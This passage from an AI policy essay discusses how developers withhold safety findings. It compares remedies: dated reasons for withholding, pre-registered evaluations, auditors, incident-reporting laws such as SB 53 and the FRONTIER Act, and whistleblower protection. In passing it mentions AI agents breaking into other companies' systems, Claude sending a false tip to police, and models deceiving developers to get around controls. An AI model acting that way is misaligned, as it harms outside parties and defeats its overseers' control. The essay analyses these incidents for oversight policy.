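The opposing view is that rules based on guesses also do harm. They can deprive people of useful products, protect large companies from small ones, and target the wrong danger. In 2019 people feared that language models would mass-produce fake news, and a strict law passed that year would not have covered agents breaking into other companies' systems. Tobacco and fossil fuels are also cases where the danger turned out to be real, and choosing only such cases leads to the conclusion that governments should have acted sooner.

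Reasoning from silence can also make the case for regulation impossible to refute. If published evidence of danger supports regulation, and the absence of such evidence shows that companies are hiding it, then no possible observation counts against regulation. The calculation above avoids this mistake because the quiet year still lowers the estimate slightly. An advocate of early regulation should be able to say what would lower it further, such as an outside inspection that found nothing.

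The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. In *Science* in 2025, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues called for science and evidence to guide AI policy, and for policy to speed up the production of evidence. Casper and colleagues would agree that policy should speed up the production of evidence. The two groups differ more over what to do until that evidence exists, and over who should bear the burden of proof.

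Scientists can't correct for selective disclosure by reviewing the published literature more carefully. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that a leading AI conference guide the field toward consensus. But a consensus drawn from published papers would have the same gaps as the papers, just as a careful review of the antidepressant journals would have found that 94% of the trials had worked.

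A government should also require stronger evidence for measures that would do more harm if the danger turned out to be imaginary. A duty to report serious incidents would burden companies relatively little, so a modest suspicion is enough to justify it. A ban on training more capable models could do the public a great deal of harm, so it would require much stronger evidence, some of which only the companies now have.

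## Ways to make reasons for withholding checkable

A company that withholds research usually asks outsiders to trust its reason. Most of the remedies below would give them something to check, either by requiring the company to record its reason when it decides to withhold or by letting someone independent see the research.

### Written reasons with an end date

Whenever a developer withholds a model or a finding, it could write a short record of what it is withholding, who made the decision, who could misuse the work, what would lead it to release the work, and when it will reconsider. If the details were dangerous, the developer could file the record with a regulator.

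A specific reason for withholding a model can be shown to be false. If a company says it is withholding a model until it has a filter for hacking requests, it will have to explain itself if it has the filter and still doesn't release the model. Specific reasons help most in distinguishing concerns about harm from commercial motives. Few companies would write "this makes us look bad", so they would give other reasons when they were protecting their reputation. A cynical company could also choose a condition that it expects will take years to meet.

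With Mythos Preview, Anthropic similarly announced which safeguards it was waiting for. OpenAI set no end date when it first withheld GPT-2.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would hold the government to a stricter version. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), each suspension order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and a final order would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. A company that redacted its safety report would have to justify the redaction, but would never have to reconsider it.

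### Review panels outside communications departments

Google's public relations staff helped screen research on sensitive topics. A company could instead give these decisions to a panel of researchers and safety staff, and treat a paper as approved if the panel misses its deadline. Lawyers could still object that a paper reveals a trade secret or breaches privacy, but would have to do so in writing. Communications staff could prepare for press coverage without editing the paper.

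This would address softened wording and the slow accumulation of objections that Brundage complained about at OpenAI. But the panel's members would still depend on the company for their pay, and they would never see a study that nobody dared to propose. Outside members would help, especially if they could publish a dissent.

Existing bodies only partly fill this role. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews models, not papers, and executives can reject its advice. The Zurich ethics committee's advice wasn't binding either.

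### Registering evaluations before running them

Before an important test, a developer could file the model's name, the method and the pass mark with an independent registrar. After the test, the developer would add the result or a reason for withholding it. Even if the entries stayed confidential, the registrar could publish the totals, so readers would know, for example, that a company had registered 40 tests and published the results of 31.

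A register would directly counter selective disclosure. In the earlier example of 100 companies, 25 had never tested their models, and another 25 had bad scores but pretended they hadn't tested either. With a register, customers could tell the two groups apart, and nearly all the companies hiding scores would do better to publish them. A register would also have shown that Meta entered 27 versions of its model on Chatbot Arena before it announced one score.

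Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register clinical trials in advance. Some researchers still leave results unreported or change what they measure, but outsiders can now detect this by comparing published articles with the register.

AI testing is harder to register because so much of it is exploratory. An engineer who tries 50 prompts in a morning can't file a form for each. Registration therefore suits the tests a company uses to justify a release. Even then, a company could run a test informally and register it only if the result looked good, so an inspector would occasionally need to compare the register with the company's computer logs. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register themselves, but not their tests.

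### Giving outside reviewers the unredacted material

An outside reviewer who reads a full report can tell the public whether the redactions matter without revealing what is in them. For example, METR disclosed in its review of Anthropic's risk report that withheld examples made the company's monitoring look weaker. A reviewer can also check whether a passage removed "for security" describes an attack or is merely embarrassing.

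*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large developers to hire an auditor every year and show it unredacted versions of everything they publish under the act. The developer and auditor couldn't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result. The developer could require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and forbid them to copy it. The largest developers would also need continuous assessment by a government-licensed organisation.

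The company would still choose and pay its auditor, and the auditor would presumably want to be hired again. The bill also seems inconsistent about what officials would see. One clause requires the company to send them the redacted audit report, while another requires it to give them an unredacted copy of any publication with redactions.

Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits but has no licensing system for the auditors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The forum wrote before the governor had signed the bill, but the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists it among three state laws enacted by October.

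### Disclosure law in December 2026

California's law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was amended to bring it closer to California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* points out that New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's.

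| | In force | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Who receives the report | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; police or another safety agency in the urgent cases | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | $3 million for repeat violations |
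| EU AI Act | Since August 2025 for the largest models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The EU's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act | Not law | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An under secretary of commerce; police in the urgent cases | $1 million per violation per day |

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When they deploy a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. About every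 three months, they must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

The law lets a developer redact these public documents only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The permitted reasons include a commercial one, trade secrets, and a harm-based one, public safety, but not avoiding embarrassment.

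A company can usually leave something embarrassing out of a summary instead of redacting it. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The maximum fine is also tiny for the companies concerned; Anthropic, for example, raised about 81,000 times that amount in its stock market listing.

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office a detailed report on a model before they put it on the market. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. Compared with California's law, the code gives the regulator more information but may give the public less.

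### Incident reporting

Regulators can warn other companies about an incident only if they hear of it in time. A reporting duty is meant to prevent late disclosure, but its effect depends on what counts as an incident.

Under SB 53, loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law defines that as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

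Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police clearly falls outside this definition. The break-in at Hugging Face probably does too, unless OpenAI's agents also deceived the company in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. The break-in would be much more likely to count under the federal FRONTIER Act, which, according to its summary, doesn't require injury in cases of stolen weights or loss of control.

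The EU has a similar problem. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, says the scope of the reporting duty depends on one definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain this.

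Reporting also informs officials much more than the public. California exempts the reports from its public records law. From 2027 its emergency office will publish annual totals without names, so customers will learn how many serious incidents there were but not which company's model caused them.

### Protecting whistleblowers and outside researchers

SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law's transparency rules. Developers also can't use contracts to prevent these reports. The employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

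If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company, which has the records, has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. This is the same test as for a decisive motive.

The protection covers only employees whose jobs include addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Others must rely on California's general whistleblower law. It doesn't protect someone who talks to a journalist, as Kokotajlo did about OpenAI's silence clauses. It also wouldn't have helped OpenAI's economists, because the law doesn't count job losses as a catastrophic risk.

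SB 53 has no comparable protection for outside researchers. A company can close the account of someone who probes its chatbot for weaknesses, or sue if its terms of service forbid such tests. Since 2022 the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but this doesn't bind companies. A legal safe harbour would stop companies from suing or banning researchers who followed agreed rules, such as giving the company time to fix a flaw before publishing it. It should exclude researchers who deceive the public, as the Zurich team did. A safe harbour would help researchers gather more evidence about everyday harm from chatbots on sale, but not about models that outsiders can't use.

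### Pooled and arm's-length funding

Researchers have less reason to please a company if its money reaches them through a fund it doesn't control. The Health Effects Institute in Boston has studied air pollution this way since 1980, with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry.

A fund for AI research would need independent scientists to choose the projects, even if it pooled money from several companies. The Council for Tobacco Research pooled company money too, but industry lawyers chose its projects. The fund should also publish at least the number and subjects of the proposals it rejects. A compulsory levy would be safer than voluntary contributions, which companies could stop after a bad result.

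Researchers also need computing power. SB 53 provides for a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and to report by January 2027. These provisions take effect only if the legislature funds them. If the University of California runs the cluster, it can accept private donations, which could make researchers dependent on private money again.

Neither a fund nor a public cluster would give researchers access to unreleased models, so developers would still decide who could study those.

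### Federal proposals to override the states

The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from setting their own rules on outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk, and its summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The summary doesn't mention any protection for employees. California's whistleblower rules might survive because whistleblowing isn't on the list of subjects the Act would override, but some of those rules protect people who report violations of other rules that would no longer apply.

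The bill went to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A Senate draft from the same month would also override state AI laws, while letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). OpenAI proposed in June that Congress copy the state laws into federal law and then override them (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

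In November, three other members of Congress took the opposite position on state rules. Their planned SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports but let states adopt stronger rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

A single federal law would spare companies from following several sets of rules. On paper, the FRONTIER Act is also stricter than California's law in several ways, including deadlines, audits and fines. The main drawback is that states couldn't fix its gaps. If companies hid bad results by leaving them out of summaries, California could no longer respond by requiring full results.

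### Two past decisions

OpenAI withheld a model when it decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The Google paper on language models leaking their training data left out a finding. According to Nicholas Carlini, company lawyers removed a result showing that a model had leaked copyrighted text.

| Remedy | GPT-6.1 Astra | The Google paper |
|---|---|---|
| Written reason with an end date | OpenAI states the test scores that a successor must reach | The lawyers give a reason for deleting the result |
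| Independent panel | Little change | The authors can appeal, and the result may stay in |
| Registered evaluations | Outsiders know that OpenAI set the pass mark in advance | The experiment is on record even if the result disappears |
| Unredacted access | A reviewer learns whether staff kept using the model | A reviewer compares the two drafts |
| Incident reporting | No change, unless the model caused a reportable incident | No change |
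| Whistleblower law | Safety staff can report a catastrophic danger | No change, because copyright isn't a catastrophic risk |
| Arm's-length funding | No change, because outsiders can't use the model | Another team can afford to look for the same leak in released models |

A written reason for withholding a model would have helped most with GPT-6.1. If OpenAI had stated the scores it was waiting for, anyone could have compared them with the scores of GPT-6.2, which it released two months later. SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to publish a reason, because it requires public reports only when a developer deploys a model.

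For the Google paper, a panel and a written record would have mattered more than any of the laws. The record might also have helped Google. The company said its lawyers were correcting inaccurate legal terms, and if that was true of every change, their notes would have shown it.

### Would companies test less?

A company that must report bad results has a reason not to look for them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a chatbot has a serious flaw. An undetected flaw has a 25% chance of causing an accident that costs the company $100 million. A test certain to find the flaw costs $1 million, and fixing it costs $4 million.

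| Rule | Expected cost of testing | Expected cost of not testing | Does the company test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company can keep the result private | $1.8 million | $5 million | Yes |
| It must publish a bad result, which costs $30 million in lost sales | $7.8 million | $5 million | No |
| It must tell only a regulator, which costs $5 million | $2.8 million | $5 million | Yes |
| It must publish, but pays an extra $100 million after an accident if it never tested | $7.8 million | $10 million | Yes |

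In the second row, a rule meant to inform the public leaves both the public and the company ignorant, and the flaw stays in the product. The objection is serious, but it applies mainly to rules that punish companies for finding a problem and leave testing optional. Governments can require the test, keep the first report confidential or penalise companies that didn't look for problems. American pilots have already been able to report their own mistakes confidentially since 1976. They report to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and get limited protection from penalties in return.

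Current law only partly addresses the problem. SB 53 doesn't treat deception as an incident if it happens in a test designed to provoke it, so companies can look for such behaviour without triggering a report. But each developer writes its own framework and must publish summaries only of the assessments it carries out under that framework, which gives it a reason to promise few. The FRONTIER Act would let officials set minimum requirements for these frameworks.

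California's 15-day deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that never searched its records might never have anything to report. An outside inspection makes it harder for a company to remain unaware of incidents. Anthropic discovered Claude's January break-in because it was preparing for such an inspection.

### Leaks, trade secrets and paperwork

Every extra person who reads a dangerous finding could leak it, and a government office holding reports from every developer would attract spies. California limits this risk by asking mostly for summaries, which would help an attacker much less than the weights or a working exploit, and by restricting who can read reports about developers' internal use of their models. Auditors can examine more detailed material on the company's premises. Some details, such as the recipe for a toxic compound, may be too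 dangerous to show even there, but a reviewer seldom needs them to judge whether a safety claim is true.

Companies also worry about trade secrets, but disclosure rules can require results without requiring methods, which are mostly what rivals want. A company might still call an awkward result a trade secret. Under SB 53, nobody outside the company routinely checks such claims, which is a good reason to add auditors who can.

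Reporting rules may also lead companies to file paperwork that isn't candid, like the legal warnings in Anthropic's S-1. Before SB 53 passed, Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association objected that the bill lacked measurable standards and that its "vague disclosure and reporting mandates" would add to companies' work, according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025).

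Lawmakers could answer both complaints by asking companies to report how many safety tests they ran on a model, how many the model failed, and how many results they withheld for each kind of reason. Companies could still choose easy tests, but an auditor could check the numbers, and a false number would be much harder to excuse than a vague sentence. The FRONTIER Act would also forbid developers to knowingly give a false impression in the reports they publish with a new model. A similar rule for risk reports would have given Anthropic a reason to reword its public claim about how much AI was speeding up its research.
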